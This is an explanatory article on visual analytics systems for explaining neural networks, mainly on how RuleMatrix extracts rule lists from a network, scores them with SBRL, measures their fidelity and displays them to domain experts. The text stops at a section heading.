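# Visual analytics systems for explaining neural networks: RuleMatrix, explAIner and their successors

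## What visual analytics adds to the explanation of neural networks

Visual analytics combines automatic computation with interactive visual displays to help people reason about data. Researchers have applied it since at least 2005 to neural networks, the models behind most current artificial intelligence. A typical system runs one or more explanation methods on a trained network and shows the results as charts, diagrams or tables that the user can filter, rearrange and test with new inputs. *RuleMatrix* (Ming, Qu and Bertini, 2018) turns a network's behaviour into a list of readable rules. *explAIner* (Spinner, Schlegel and colleagues, 2019) combines many explanation methods in one tool.

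People want such systems because an accurate network can still be unusable. Ming and colleagues recall a health-care project in which a neural network scored significantly higher than logistic regression, an older statistical method that fits one coefficient to each input. The team still chose logistic regression because its medical experts thought the network was too risky to use on real patients when nobody could see how it reached its outputs. The regression coefficients had fairly clear meanings, and a reader could use them to spot problematic patterns in the data.

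### What a network computes, and why its weights explain little

A classifier assigns an input to one of several classes. The input is a list of numbers called features, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image or a patient's age, blood pressure and cholesterol. The output is another list, usually one probability per class. A network that screens for heart disease might output 0.83 for "ill" and 0.17 for "healthy".

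Between input and output lie layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the products, and passes the sum through a fixed non-linear function. Tzeng and Ma (2005), in *Opening the Black Box*, write the value of neuron j in the layer after the input as

Hⱼ = f(W₁ⱼI₁ + W₂ⱼI₂ + … + WₘⱼIₘ), where f(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

The I's are the input features, the W's are the weights on their connections to neuron j, and f maps any sum to a value between 0 and 1, which is the neuron's activation. Neurons in the next layer apply the same operation to this layer's activations. The weights start random, and training adjusts them step by step to reduce the error between the network's outputs and the correct labels on a set of examples. After training, only the activations change from one input to the next, because the weights are fixed.

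Anyone with the network's file can print these numbers, but as Tzeng and Ma put it, they give "no direct clues" to how the network does its task. A large weight may have little effect. If blood pressure feeds a neuron through a weight of 10, and that neuron feeds the output through a weight of 0.01, then blood pressure has almost no influence by that route. The size of a weight also depends on the feature's units. A cholesterol level in millimoles per litre is a number about 39 times smaller than the same level in milligrams per decilitre, so it needs a weight about 39 times larger to have the same effect.

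Worse, the features that matter differ from input to input. Tzeng and Ma trained a small network to classify the points of a magnetic resonance scan of a head as brain or other material. The network classified one point outside the brain mainly by its position and brightness. For a point inside the brain, the same weights made it rely on almost every input except the gradient magnitude, a measure of how sharply brightness changes there. High-performing networks are much larger, with millions of parameters according to *Visual Analytics in Deep Learning*, a 2018 survey by Hohman, Kahng and colleagues.

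### Kinds of explanation

A local explanation covers a single prediction, such as why the network classified one point as brain. A global explanation describes the model's behaviour over many inputs, often a whole dataset.

The most common local explanation is feature attribution, which scores how much each part of the input, or feature, contributed to one prediction. *State of the Art of Visual Analytics for eXplainable Deep Learning* (La Rosa, Blasilli and colleagues, 2023), a survey of 67 systems, describes gradient methods for computing these scores, which measure how fast the output changes as each feature changes slightly, and perturbation methods, which erase or edit a feature and record how the output changes. The scores usually appear as a heatmap over the pixels of an image, or as a bar for each measurement in a patient record.

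Another approach is to train a surrogate model, a simple model that people can read and that imitates the outputs of the complex one. LIME, a widely used method, builds a local surrogate. It makes many altered copies of one input, collects the network's outputs for them, and fits a linear model to the results. The linear model's coefficients serve as feature attributions that are valid only near that input.

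A global surrogate has to approximate the network across all inputs. It may be a decision tree or a rule list, which is an ordered series of IF-THEN rules in which the first rule that fits an input determines the output. Ming and colleagues give the example `IF knees_hurt = True THEN rain = 0.9`. The 0.9 is the rule's confidence, meaning the probability it assigns to the predicted class. The rule's support is the amount of data it applies to, here the number of days with sore knees. A confidence of 0.9 based on ten days is much weaker evidence than one based on a thousand.

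A surrogate needs a measure of how well it imitates. Fidelity is the share of inputs on which the surrogate gives the same output as the network. Accuracy is the share on which a model's output matches the true label. The two are easy to confuse, because the arithmetic is identical and only the answer key changes. Suppose a hospital knows the true diagnosis of 100 patients, and a network correctly classifies 80 of them as ill or healthy. Two rule lists might compare with it like this:

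| Patients | Rule list A | Rule list B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Network and rule list both right | 77 | 70 |
| Network and rule list both wrong | 18 | 5 |
| Only the network right | 3 | 10 |
| Only the rule list right | 2 | 15 |
| **Fidelity to the network** | **95%** | **75%** |
| **Accuracy** | **79%** | **85%** |

List B makes better diagnoses and can be used for them without the network. List A describes the network better because it reproduces 18 of the network's 20 mistakes, so it is more useful to someone who wants to know where the network goes wrong.

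Even perfect fidelity to a network's outputs does not guarantee faithfulness, which is the degree to which an explanation reflects the computation that produced those outputs. For example, if older patients in the data nearly always have higher blood pressure, a surrogate can use blood pressure where the network uses age and still match the network's output on nearly every record.

### From one explanation to a series of questions

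All of these methods can produce static pictures without an interactive display, but visual analytics is useful because people rarely have just one question. *Visual Analytics* (Keim, Andrienko and colleagues, 2008) gave the field its standard definition, which is automated analysis combined with interactive visualizations for understanding, reasoning and decision-making on very large and complex data. Ordinary visualization, by contrast, need not serve an analysis task or use advanced algorithms. Designers of visualizations have long followed the rule of giving an overview first, then letting the user zoom, filter and ask for details. Keim and others amended this rule to put analysis before the overview. Neural networks seem to require that first step, since a picture of a million raw weights doesn't give a useful overview.

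*Knowledge Generation Model for Visual Analytics*, by Sacha, Stoffel and colleagues (2014), describes what a person does with such a display as three nested loops: exploration, verification and knowledge generation. In a hypothetical case, a doctor using the heart-disease network from above might ask why it flagged a 74-year-old woman whose blood pressure and cholesterol are normal.

Exploration consists of actions and findings. The doctor opens the patient's record in the system (an action) and sees a bar chart of feature attributions in which age has by far the longest bar. The long bar is a finding, which Sacha and colleagues define as an interesting observation that the analyst has not yet interpreted. The absence of an expected pattern would also be a finding. A static explanation would end here, and the doctor would know that age mattered but not whether to worry about it.

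Verification starts when the doctor forms a hypothesis, for example that the network flags old people largely regardless of their other measurements. If so, there should be many false alarms among elderly patients with normal readings. The doctor filters the records to patients over 70 with normal blood pressure and cholesterol. The network flags 30 of these 50 patients, and only 6 of the 30 have heart disease. The doctor interprets this finding in medical terms and gains the insight that a positive output is usually wrong for this group. Sacha and colleagues treat an insight that rests on weak evidence as only a new hypothesis. Since 50 patients from one hospital are not many, the doctor repeats the check on another hospital's records.

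If the pattern holds there, the doctor may come to trust it, and it becomes knowledge, or "justified belief" in the model's terms. From then on, the doctor orders a further test before acting on a positive output for such a patient. The knowledge also leads to new hypotheses, for instance that the network misses disease in young patients. In practice, analysts do not go through the loops in this order. They often pursue several hypotheses at once, and they find answers to questions they had not asked.

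The count of false alarms in the example came from the network's outputs and the true diagnoses, so it stands even if the attribution chart was wrong about age. Interacting with such a system can therefore give the user a check that the explanation alone cannot, but only if the display includes the raw predictions and the user thinks to look at them. The doctor has also learned about the network rather than about whether age causes heart disease, and people can easily confuse the two when reading a chart of attributions.

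### Tasks and users

While trying to understand a model, the doctor found where it fails. Developers also repair the model. *Towards Better Analysis of Machine Learning Models* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2017) sorted the field's work into understanding, diagnosis and refinement, and Spinner and colleagues later organised explAIner around the same three tasks.

Understanding means finding out why a model behaves as it does. Liu and colleagues describe a display that shows each test image as a dot and places images with similar activations close together. After training, the dots separate by class, and many misclassified images sit among the dots of another class, such as a handwritten 3 that looks much like a 5. Diagnosis means finding out why training fails or why performance is poor. The confusion wheel arranges the classes in a circle and links them with bands that show how many samples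 of one class the model assigned to another. Refinement means using these findings to improve the model. In one example, an analyst picked 43 training samples from a tree that grouped similar samples, and the classifier trained on them reached an accuracy of 97.43%. When Liu and colleagues wrote, most work had focused on understanding, and work on the other two tasks had only recently begun.

Hohman and colleagues divide the people who do these tasks into model developers, who build and train networks; model users, who have some technical background and apply existing networks; and non-experts. Spinner and colleagues keep the first two groups and add model novices, who want to learn about machine learning. A domain expert such as a doctor does not fit neatly into any of these groups. The doctor may know nothing about networks and not care to learn, but still has to decide what to do with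 the output.

A good display for a developer can be a bad one for a doctor. DeepEyes, a system for developers, highlights filters (small pattern detectors inside an image network) that contribute nothing to the output, so that the developer can delete them. A doctor must decide whether to rely on a prediction for a particular patient, and is better served by an explanation in terms of symptoms and measurements. Ming and colleagues add that domain experts have theories from years of research that the models do not use. A doctor may recognise that a reason is medically absurd where a developer would see only a large attribution score.

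Few systems have served end users such as clinicians. La Rosa and colleagues assigned each of the 67 systems in their survey to the least expert users who could fully understand it. Of these, 27 required people who design new networks, 30 required people trained to apply existing ones, and 10 were suitable for end users. All 10 relied on feature attribution, and none showed what individual neurons had learned. This count reflects what researchers chose to build and does not prove that doctors could never use the other kinds of display, a question La Rosa and colleagues call an open research topic. Some teams have tried to serve both experts in neural networks and end users. Krause, Dasgupta and colleagues (2017), whose team included two researchers from a medical school, designed the system in *A Workflow for Visual Diagnostics of Binary Classifiers using Instance-Level Explanations* for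 data scientists and domain experts together.

### A short history

By the 1990s, before visual analytics, researchers had diagrams of neural networks that drew each weight as a square or triangle of matching size, but these didn't show the data passing through the network. In 2005, Tzeng and Ma presented a system that did. When the user selected a point or region in a brain scan, the system redrew the network diagram for that selection, with thicker lines for more important connections. Tzeng and Ma also used the diagram to identify four unimportant hidden neurons. Removing them reduced the computation needed for classification by 15% and changed the result by only about 0.5%.

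A diagram that draws every neuron and connection is readable for a few dozen neurons, but networks for image recognition soon had thousands. CNNVis, which Liu and colleagues describe in their 2017 overview, groups similar neurons and similar layers, draws one representative of each group, and bundles the connections between them. This allowed it to display networks with millions of connections.

Many of the best-known systems date from 2016 to 2019. Google's TensorBoard drew a network as a graph of operations and plotted its progress during training. Facebook's engineers used ActiVis to compare activations across groups of inputs. LSTMVis and RNNVis visualized recurrent networks, which read a text one word at a time and carry a memory forward. RuleMatrix worked only from a network's inputs and outputs, and explAIner was built on TensorBoard.

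Choo and Liu (2018), in *Visual Analytics for Explainable Deep Learning*, noted that most of this work covered basic image and recurrent networks, and they listed models built on attention among the challenges ahead. Attention computes, for each input, how much weight a layer should give to its different parts. Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, consist largely of it. Xing, Beaucamp and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding How Humans Inject Knowledge into Machine Learning Workflows through Visual Analytics*, found no transformers or large language models among the systems they surveyed from 2016 to 2018, few from 2019 to 2021, and a dominant share from 2022 to 2025. Over the whole decade, however, convolutional networks, an older type used for images, were still more common, at 24.5% of the papers against 19.6% for transformers and large language models. The newer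 systems also have to explain much larger networks, since a language model can have billions of weights, while Tzeng and Ma's network fitted on one screen.

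## How RuleMatrix extracts rules from a neural network

RuleMatrix feeds inputs to a trained network, records the class the network predicts for each one, and fits a rule list to these pairs. Because it doesn't use the network's internals, the procedure is the same for a network of any size, though a short rule list may imitate a large network badly.

Researchers call this pedagogical rule extraction, because the network acts as the teacher and the rule list as the student. *A Survey of Neural Trees* (2022) contrasts it with decompositional techniques, which derive rules from a network's neurons and connections, and eclectic techniques, which mix the two. Decompositional methods depend on how the network is built. *NN2Rules* (2022) reports that existing ones assumed a single hidden layer of neurons with the S-shaped function f from Tzeng and Ma's formula, which rules out most networks in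 use today. A pedagogical method only needs to run the model, so RuleMatrix also works on other opaque classifiers.

The main idea of RuleMatrix's extraction method comes from TREPAN, a program that Craven and Shavlik presented in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (1996). TREPAN builds a decision tree using the network as an oracle, which gives a class for any input, including inputs that nobody has measured. For example, a program that learns from hospital records is normally limited to the patients in those records, but with an oracle it can generate a hypothetical patient and get a label immediately.

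The RuleMatrix algorithm has four steps:

1. Estimate how the training data are distributed.
2. Draw new inputs from that estimate.
3. Run the network on the new inputs and record its outputs.
4. Train a rule list on the new inputs, with the network's outputs as the labels.

The true labels play no part. The aim is a list R with high fidelity to the network F, which Ming and colleagues write for a set of inputs X as

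fidelity(R) = (1/|X|) · Σ [F(x) = R(x)], summed over all x in X.

The bracket equals 1 when the two outputs match and 0 when they differ, and |X| is the number of inputs.

### Drawing new inputs

Ming and colleagues train the rule list on generated inputs because the list should match the network on cases outside the training data, and because a small dataset may have too few rows to train a good list. Their diabetes dataset, for example, has 576 training rows, so generating four samples per row gives the rule learner 2,304.

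Purely random inputs work less well. In *NeuroRule*, Kodavanti, Shahrzad and Miikkulainen (2026) used an evolutionary algorithm to extract rules from medical networks, first with the original patient data as inputs and then with values drawn at random between each feature's minimum and maximum. With random inputs, the rules' accuracy on held-out patients fell from 90.0% to 83.5% in one setting on the heart data, and from 89.9% to 82.4% in another on the breast cancer data. They suspect that a network's outputs are unreliable in regions where it had little training data, and that fitting rules to those outputs was wasted effort.

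RuleMatrix therefore draws inputs that resemble the training data. It separates the discrete features d, such as sex or type of chest pain, from the continuous features z, such as age or cholesterol, and factorises their joint density:

f(d, z) = Pr(d) · f(z | d)

Pr(d) is the share of training rows with exactly that combination of discrete values. If 12 of 300 patients are women with typical chest pain, it is 0.04. The second factor is a kernel density estimate. It places a bell-shaped Gaussian curve on each row that has those discrete values and averages the curves:

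f(z | d) = (1/|S|) · Σ N(z; s, H), summed over all s in S.

S contains the continuous values of the matching rows, and N(z; s, H) is the normal density centred on s. The matrix H sets the width of the curves. RuleMatrix chooses it with Silverman's rule of thumb, a standard formula that makes the curves narrower as the data grow:

√Hᵢᵢ = ((c + 2) · n / 4)^(−1/(c + 4)) · σᵢ

Here c is the number of continuous features, n the number of training rows, and σᵢ the standard deviation of feature i. All off-diagonal entries of H are zero.

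Sampling from this estimate amounts to picking a training row at random, keeping its discrete values, and adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation √Hᵢᵢ to each continuous value.

RuleMatrix's sampler can never produce a combination of discrete values that is absent from the training data. Ten yes/no features allow 1,024 combinations, so a dataset of 300 patients must lack most of them. The network will still classify a patient with a missing combination, but the extraction never compares the rule list with the network on such patients. Craven and Shavlik's TREPAN has the opposite weakness. It models each feature separately, so it can produce combinations that never occurred together, including impossible ones such as a pregnant man. RuleMatrix can also produce odd inputs, because it adds noise to each continuous feature independently. A sampled patient may be 10 cm taller and 15 kg lighter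 than the real patient the sample was based on.

### From numbers to candidate rules

The rule learner in RuleMatrix accepts only conditions that are true or false, so the program must first cut each continuous feature into intervals. It does this by minimum description length discretisation, using Lin's *mdlp-discretization* code, which follows a criterion by Usama Fayyad. The method sorts the samples by one feature and chooses the cut that leaves the classes least mixed on the two sides. It measures mixing by entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the share of each class, and weights each side by its number of samples. Suppose four samples of class A come before four of class B. A cut in the middle gives an entropy of 0. A cut one place later leaves four A's and one B on the left, and the weighted entropy is 0.45. The method then cuts the resulting intervals in the same way, stopping when a further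 cut would take more bits to describe than it saves in describing the labels.

These labels come from the network, so the cuts fall where the network's outputs change. A threshold in a finished rule is therefore an estimate of a boundary in the network's behaviour, and a doctor shouldn't mistake it for a medical cut-off.

With 20 features of three intervals each, the intervals can form 60 single conditions, 1,710 pairs and 30,780 triples. FP-Growth, a standard algorithm for finding frequent combinations, keeps only those with enough support, meaning those that fit a large enough share of the samples. *Scalable Bayesian Rule Lists* (Yang, Rudin and Seltzer, 2016) set the minimum support so that about 300 candidates remained. At a minimum of 5%, a condition that fits 1% of the samples can never become a rule, even if the network behaves unusually on those samples.

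### Choosing and ordering the rules

There are about 5 × 10²⁴ ways to choose and order ten rules from 300 candidates. RuleMatrix searches the possible lists with Scalable Bayesian Rule Lists (SBRL), an algorithm by Yang and colleagues. SBRL scores each list by its posterior probability, which is proportional to a likelihood (how well the list separates the classes) times a prior (how well its size matches what the user asked for).

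For two classes and the usual settings, the likelihood is the product, over all rules j and the default at the end, of

Nⱼ₀! · Nⱼ₁! / (Nⱼ₀ + Nⱼ₁ + 1)!

where Nⱼ₀ and Nⱼ₁ count the samples of each class that rule j captures. A rule captures a sample if it fits and no earlier rule does. Ten captured samples of a single class contribute a factor of 1/11, while an even split of five and five contributes 1/2,772. The score therefore favours rules that capture nearly pure groups.

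The prior has three parts. The number of rules, m, follows a Poisson distribution around a target λ that the user sets, so its probability is proportional to λᵐ/m!. With λ = 5, this term is about 660,000 times smaller for a list of 20 rules than for a list of 5. The number of conditions in each rule follows another Poisson distribution, around a target η. The prior gives equal probability to candidates with the same number of conditions. Ming and colleagues chose SBRL partly for these controls and partly because it extends easily to more than two classes.

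The search starts from a random list with one rule. At each step it adds, removes or swaps rules at random and scores the result. Yang and colleagues ran 20 searches of 5,000 steps each. They also proved an upper bound on the score of any list with a given beginning, so the program can immediately reject a first rule that can't lead to a competitive list. On a dataset of finished tic-tac-toe boards, a list that began with two uninformative rules could reach a log score of at most −272.5, below the −105.0 of a list the program had already found.

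Because the search is random and many lists score almost equally well, a different sample can produce a very different list. On one part of the tic-tac-toe data, SBRL returned eight rules for the eight ways X can get three in a row. On another part, it returned eight rules for the eight ways O can get three in a row. Both lists classified nearly every test board correctly. Depending on which list they read, a person might conclude that the model checks for X's or that it checks for O's.

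### A worked example: iris flowers

The Iris dataset holds measurements of 150 flowers, 50 each from the species setosa, versicolor and virginica. The RuleMatrix code repository gives a rule list for a neural network trained on this dataset. The table below follows five samples through the first three steps, starting from three real flowers. The noise and the network's labels are invented for illustration. The table omits the two sepal measurements because the final rule list does not use them.

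| Training flower (petal length, width in cm) | Noise | New sample | Network's label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.4, 0.2 (setosa) | +0.3, +0.1 | 1.7, 0.3 | setosa |
| 1.4, 0.2 (setosa) | +1.3, +0.6 | 2.7, 0.8 | versicolor |
| 4.7, 1.4 (versicolor) | −0.6, −0.2 | 4.1, 1.2 | versicolor |
| 4.7, 1.4 (versicolor) | +0.6, +0.4 | 5.3, 1.8 | virginica |
| 6.0, 2.5 (virginica) | +0.4, −0.2 | 6.4, 2.3 | virginica |

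Noise of this size is realistic, since Silverman's rule gives a standard deviation of about 0.9 cm for petal length with four continuous features and 112 training flowers. In the second and fourth rows, the sample has moved so far that the network assigns it a different species from the original flower.

The program produced three rules and a default from a few hundred such samples. The repository shows only the probabilities. With the usual settings, SBRL computes each probability as (samples of that class + 1) / (all captured samples + 3). The counts below are the smallest whole numbers that reproduce the published values under this formula.

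| Rule | Setosa | Versicolor | Virginica | Probability of the predicted class |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IF petal length < 2.98 THEN setosa | 74 | 3 | 0 | 0.94 |
| ELSE IF petal width > 2.06 THEN virginica | 0 | 0 | 47 | 0.96 |
| ELSE IF petal length < 4.73 THEN versicolor | 0 | 57 | 1 | 0.95 |
| ELSE virginica | 0 | 7 | 35 | 0.80 |

The counts add up to 224, which is two samples for each of 112 flowers. The code's default rate is two samples per flower, and 112 is three quarters of the dataset. The list agrees with the network on 213 of the 224 samples, a fidelity of 95% on the data used to build it.

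The three versicolor samples in the first row help show where the network's boundary between setosa and versicolor lies, which the real flowers could not do. In the dataset, no setosa petal is longer than 1.9 cm and no versicolor petal is shorter than 3 cm, so a rule list trained only on the real flowers could put its threshold anywhere in that gap with equal success. The invented flowers fill the gap with examples labelled by the network.

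Each rule after the first also has the unstated condition that no earlier rule applies. The third rule covers only flowers whose petals are no wider than 2.06 cm, because the second rule already covers the wider ones. The reader of a long list has to remember many such exclusions. Unordered rule sets avoid this, but their rules for different classes can fit the same input. Müller, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Compactness and Reducing Ambiguity of CFIRE Rule-Based Explanations*, measured how often this happened with one extraction method. It affected between 22% and 33% of inputs on Abalone, a dataset of shellfish measurements, and up to 79% on a credit dataset.

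### How well the lists imitate

Ming and colleagues tested the algorithm on seven public datasets. For each dataset, they trained neural networks with one, two and four hidden layers, as well as a support vector machine (SVM), an older kind of classifier that is also hard to interpret. They drew four samples per training row, or two for the large Adult dataset, and repeated every extraction ten times. The table gives the mean fidelities as percentages. The last column, added here, gives the share of the most common true class in each dataset.

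| Dataset | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers | SVM | Commonest class |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Breast Cancer | 95.5 | 94.5 | 95.0 | 95.9 | 63 |
| Wine | 93.1 | 94.0 | 94.0 | 91.3 | 40 |
| Iris | 96.3 | 97.9 | 94.7 | 97.4 | 33 |
| Pima (diabetes) | 89.6 | 89.9 | 89.5 | 91.8 | 65 |
| Abalone | 88.5 | 88.6 | 86.8 | 90.1 | 43 |
| Bank Marketing | 96.4 | 92.1 | 89.1 | 97.0 | 88 |
| Adult (income) | 95.0 | 94.8 | 93.2 | 96.7 | 76 |

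Depth makes a clear difference only on Bank Marketing, where fidelity falls by more than seven points between one layer and four. On the smallest datasets, the differences between columns mean little. If the test set was a quarter of the Iris data, it had 38 flowers, and each disagreement lowers fidelity by 2.6 points.

The experiment has no baseline, such as a rule list that ignores the input and always outputs the most common class, so readers can't tell how much the rules contribute to the agreement. About 88% of the customers in the Bank Marketing data turned the bank's offer down. If the four-layer network outputs "no" about that often, a constant "no" would match it on 88% of customers, and the extracted rules would add only about one point. The network may well output "no" more often than that, since classifiers tend to neglect rare classes, and a constant "no" could then match it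 even better than the rules do. On Abalone, the rules clearly contribute to the agreement, even though the fidelities are the lowest in the table, because a constant answer would match only about 43% of the labels.

The table also doesn't give the lengths of the lists, so a reader cannot tell whether reaching 89.1% required 20 rules or 200. It doesn't compare the lists with those from any other extraction method, or with rules learned directly from the data.

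Craven and Shavlik did compare the trees TREPAN extracted from networks with trees trained directly on the true labels. On a heart-disease dataset, the network was 84.5% accurate, the tree extracted from it was 81.8% accurate, and a tree built by C4.5, a standard tree learner, was 71.0% accurate. The extracted trees were also more accurate than C4.5's on the other three datasets, and their fidelity ranged from 85.7% to 95.9%. The network had evidently learned something that C4.5 could not learn from the same records by itself.

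High fidelity does not guarantee that a surrogate is faithful to the model. Mairhöfer, Krause and colleagues make the same point about surrogates for random forests in *Interpreting Random Forests* (2026).

### More samples, longer lists

To find out how many samples the method needs, Ming and colleagues trained networks with four hidden layers of 50 neurons on the Abalone, Bank Marketing and Pima datasets. They extracted rule lists at six sampling rates, from 0.25 to 8 samples per training row, with ten runs each. Fidelity generally rose with the sampling rate, but the lists became much longer.

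The SBRL score partly explains why the rule list grows with the number of samples. The prior on length does not depend on the sample count, but the likelihood is a product over all samples. A small group of inputs on which the network deviates from a rule may contribute three samples at a low sampling rate and thirty at a high one, and thirty consistent samples can easily outweigh the penalty for one more rule. More samples also support finer intervals in the discretisation step. Lowering λ does little to shorten the list once there are thousands of samples.

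To balance fidelity against the length of the rule list, Ming and colleagues suggest starting at one sample per training row and raising the rate until the fidelity is good or the list exceeds an acceptable length, such as 60 rules. They had confirmed that people could read the display only for lists below 60 rules and 20 features. They concede that complex models may need hundreds of rules to reach acceptable fidelity. Their interface can hide rules with little support or confidence, which shortens the display but doesn't change the underlying list.

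Running time also limits the sampling rate. Extracting a list of 40 rules from 7,000 samples with 20 features took up to three minutes on a PC. Estimating the distribution and sampling took less than a second, FP-Growth less than ten seconds, and SBRL more than two minutes. With 200,000 samples and 14 features, SBRL took about half an hour on a server. A user who raises the rate has to wait for the result, which is awkward in an interactive tool.

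Later work suggests that rule models often contain many rules that contribute little. Müller, Schneider and colleagues pruned 2,100 rule sets extracted from 700 small networks by removing the rules that seldom decided an output. When they allowed a small loss of agreement with the networks on the samples used for extraction, the rule sets shrank by 31% to 45% on average, and agreement on new data hardly changed. However, these rule sets were unordered. Pruning could do more harm in a rule list, because removing a rule passes its samples to the rules below.

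Kodavanti and colleagues searched for rules that were short and agreed with the network. In one setting on heart disease, the average number of conditions fell from 132 to 7, while accuracy fell only from 90.0% to 89.3%. This helps anyone who wants a short diagnostic rule, but they tested the finished rules against the true diagnoses, not the network's predictions. On breast cancer patients with extreme measurements, the rules from their first experiment were right 90.9% of the time and the network 75.9%. This 15-point gap means the rules and the network disagreed on at least 15% of those cases, so the rules' fidelity there was at most 85%.

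### Why the method needs meaningful columns

A rule such as "IF plasma glucose > 176 THEN diabetes" is informative to a doctor because the plasma glucose column means the same thing for every patient. Pixel 412 may show an ear in one photograph and a wall in the next, so "IF pixel 412 > 0.6" explains nothing even if it predicts well. Raw text has the same problem when the columns are word positions. Ming and colleagues therefore exclude image classification and speech recognition from the method's scope.

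The sampling step would also fail on images. For the standard set of 60,000 handwritten digits, each with 784 pixels, Silverman's rule gives a noise level of 98% of each pixel's standard deviation, and the noise is independent for each pixel. It would obscure the sampled digits, and the rule list would describe how the network classifies noise. For a dataset with four measurements per flower, the same formula gives about half a standard deviation, and the samples still resemble measurements of real flowers.

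### Rule learners since RuleMatrix

The last step of the algorithm can use other rule learners, though Ming and colleagues listed the lack of efficient ones as a limitation. *Learning certifiably optimal rule lists* (Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues, 2017) introduced CORELS, which finds the best possible list for categorical data and proves that no better one exists, often within seconds. SBRL's random search provides no such proof. However, CORELS handles only two classes and still chooses from rules mined in advance. *Scalable Rule Lists Learning with Sampling* (Pellegrina, 2024) presented SamRuLe, which learns from a sample of a large dataset and guarantees a list close to the optimum. It is up to a hundred times faster than exact methods, so it could shorten the half-hour waits.

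*CFIRE* (Müller, Toborek and colleagues, 2025), the method behind the pruning study, derives its rules from local explanations. It computes feature attributions for many inputs, looks for sets of features that are often important together, and draws the smallest boxes around inputs with the same output. The resulting rules depend on the attributions being right, can use only features that were important in the attributions, and don't cover regions without data. RuleMatrix's list, by contrast, may use any feature that helps to predict the network's output, and its default rule covers everything the other rules leave over.

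A third group of methods learns rules by gradient descent, the way neural networks are trained. NeuRules (2026) learns a rule list's thresholds, conditions and order together, so it doesn't need separate steps to discretise the data or mine candidates. In *What Do Differentiable Rule Learners Need?*, Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez (2026) found that most of the performance of such learners came from how the rules are weighted. Random rules with learned weights were more accurate than every published gradient-trained rule learner they tried. Their own system, FLARE, performed about as well as random forests on 42 datasets and beat the other rule learners by 8 to 12 points on a performance measure averaged over classes.

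FLARE gets this accuracy by giving up the rule list. Every rule that fits an input, even partly, adds or subtracts points for each class, and FLARE predicts the class with the most points. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez give the example of an income prediction for one 27-year-old, which adds up contributions from more than 30 rules. Most of these contributions are tiny. In a RuleMatrix list, a single rule would have decided the same case, and the reader would only have to check that none of the rules above it applied.

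## How RuleMatrix displays the rules and what users do with them

A long rule list is hard to read. Twenty-two rules with two conditions each contain 44 thresholds, and a printout doesn't show which rules cover many cases or which ones imitate the network badly. RuleMatrix shows both in an interactive display of the list. Ming and colleagues designed it for domain experts such as doctors and financial analysts, around four questions they have about a model.

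| Question | Where the user looks |
| --- | --- |
| What has the model learned? | The matrix of rules |
| How certain is each rule? | The probability at the end of its row (confidence) and the width of its branch in the data flow (support) |
| Why did the model make this prediction? | The rule that the system highlights for a single input |
| Where is the model likely to fail? | The support view, which marks the model's errors under each rule |

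### The matrix and the data flow

In the matrix, each row is a rule and each column is a feature. If a rule has a condition on a feature, the corresponding cell contains a small histogram of the feature's values, with a translucent grey box over the interval that satisfies the condition. The bars inside the interval are darker, so the user can see how strict the condition is and how many cases meet it. Cells without a condition are blank. Each row ends with the probability of the predicted class, printed in that class's colour, and a stacked bar with the probabilities of all classes.

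With text in place of the histograms, the iris rules from the previous section would look like this:

| Rule | Petal length (cm) | Petal width (cm) | Output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | < 2.98 | | setosa 0.94 |
| 2 | | > 2.06 | virginica 0.96 |
| 3 | < 4.73 | | versicolor 0.95 |
| Default | | | virginica 0.80 |

To see how the list uses petal length, a reader only has to look down one column. In a text list, each rule has its own features in its own order. Someone comparing "IF BMI > 30 AND age > 45" with "IF glucose > 120 AND age > 50 AND BMI > 33" must find and match the features, and repeat this for every further rule. Text also makes it easy to confuse 29 < x with x < 29, as three of the nine people who tested RuleMatrix complained. Yuan, Barr and colleagues (2022), in *Visual Exploration of Machine Learning Model Behavior with Hierarchical Surrogate Rule Sets*, cite a controlled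 experiment in which aligned features made readers faster but hardly more accurate.

The data flow to the left of the matrix shows that each rule applies only to the cases left over by all earlier rules, which the matrix alone doesn't show. It is a Sankey diagram, so the width of each band is proportional to the number of cases. A vertical band starts with all the data, and the cases captured by each rule branch off to the side. For the 224 iris samples, 77 would branch off at the first rule, 47 at the second and 58 at the third, leaving 42 for the default. The bands are coloured by class label, so a branch with several colours means that the rule captures cases from more than one class. A thin branch beside a confident output means that the rule is based on few cases.

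The user can click a cell to enlarge its histogram, or switch the histograms to show only the cases that no earlier rule has captured. For the third iris rule, switching would remove the short-petaled flowers captured by the first rule and show how the 4.73 cm threshold divides the remaining flowers.

### Rule errors and network errors

A rule can mislead a doctor if it describes the network inaccurately, or if it describes the network accurately but the network itself is wrong. RuleMatrix's support view measures these two problems separately for each rule.

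A number from 0 to 100 gives the rule's fidelity on the cases it captures. An arc around the number is green above 80, yellow from 50 to 80 and red below 50. Next to it, a row of boxes shows the network's predictions for the same cases, coloured by predicted class and striped where the prediction doesn't match the true label. Suppose a rule captures 50 patients. If its fidelity is 96 and the striped boxes cover 20 patients, the rule describes the network well, and the doctor should distrust the network for patients like these. If the fidelity is 60 and there are hardly any stripes, the network's predictions are mostly correct and the doctor should distrust the rule.

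The colour scale is lenient for models with two classes. A rule outputs the class that the network gave to most of the generated samples the rule captured, so with two classes its fidelity on those samples can't be below 50%. Red should therefore almost never appear, and a rule that contradicts the network in 40% of cases is still yellow.

The stripes also don't show the true class of a misclassified case, which the user can infer when there are two classes but not when there are four. Ming and colleagues tried a design that also showed the true labels, but dropped it after two graduate students in an informal pilot found it "confusing" and "distracting".

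### Filtering rules and data

Users can set a minimum support and a minimum confidence. RuleMatrix collapses the rules that fall below either threshold into rows that users can reopen. It is important that these rows stay visible, because the collapsed rules still capture their cases before the rules further down the list.

Data filters restrict the display to cases within chosen ranges, such as patients over 60. The flow and the support view then cover only those patients, and many rules lose so much support that the rule filter collapses them too. A table below the matrix lists the individual records.

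To find out why the network made a particular prediction, the user enters the values for that case. The system returns the network's prediction and highlights the first rule that fits, which may give a different class from the network. In the diabetes case below, the rule list has an overall fidelity of 91%, so this happens for about one patient in eleven. The user can notice the mismatch, but then has no explanation of the network's prediction for that patient.

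### A hypothetical student and a cancer classifier

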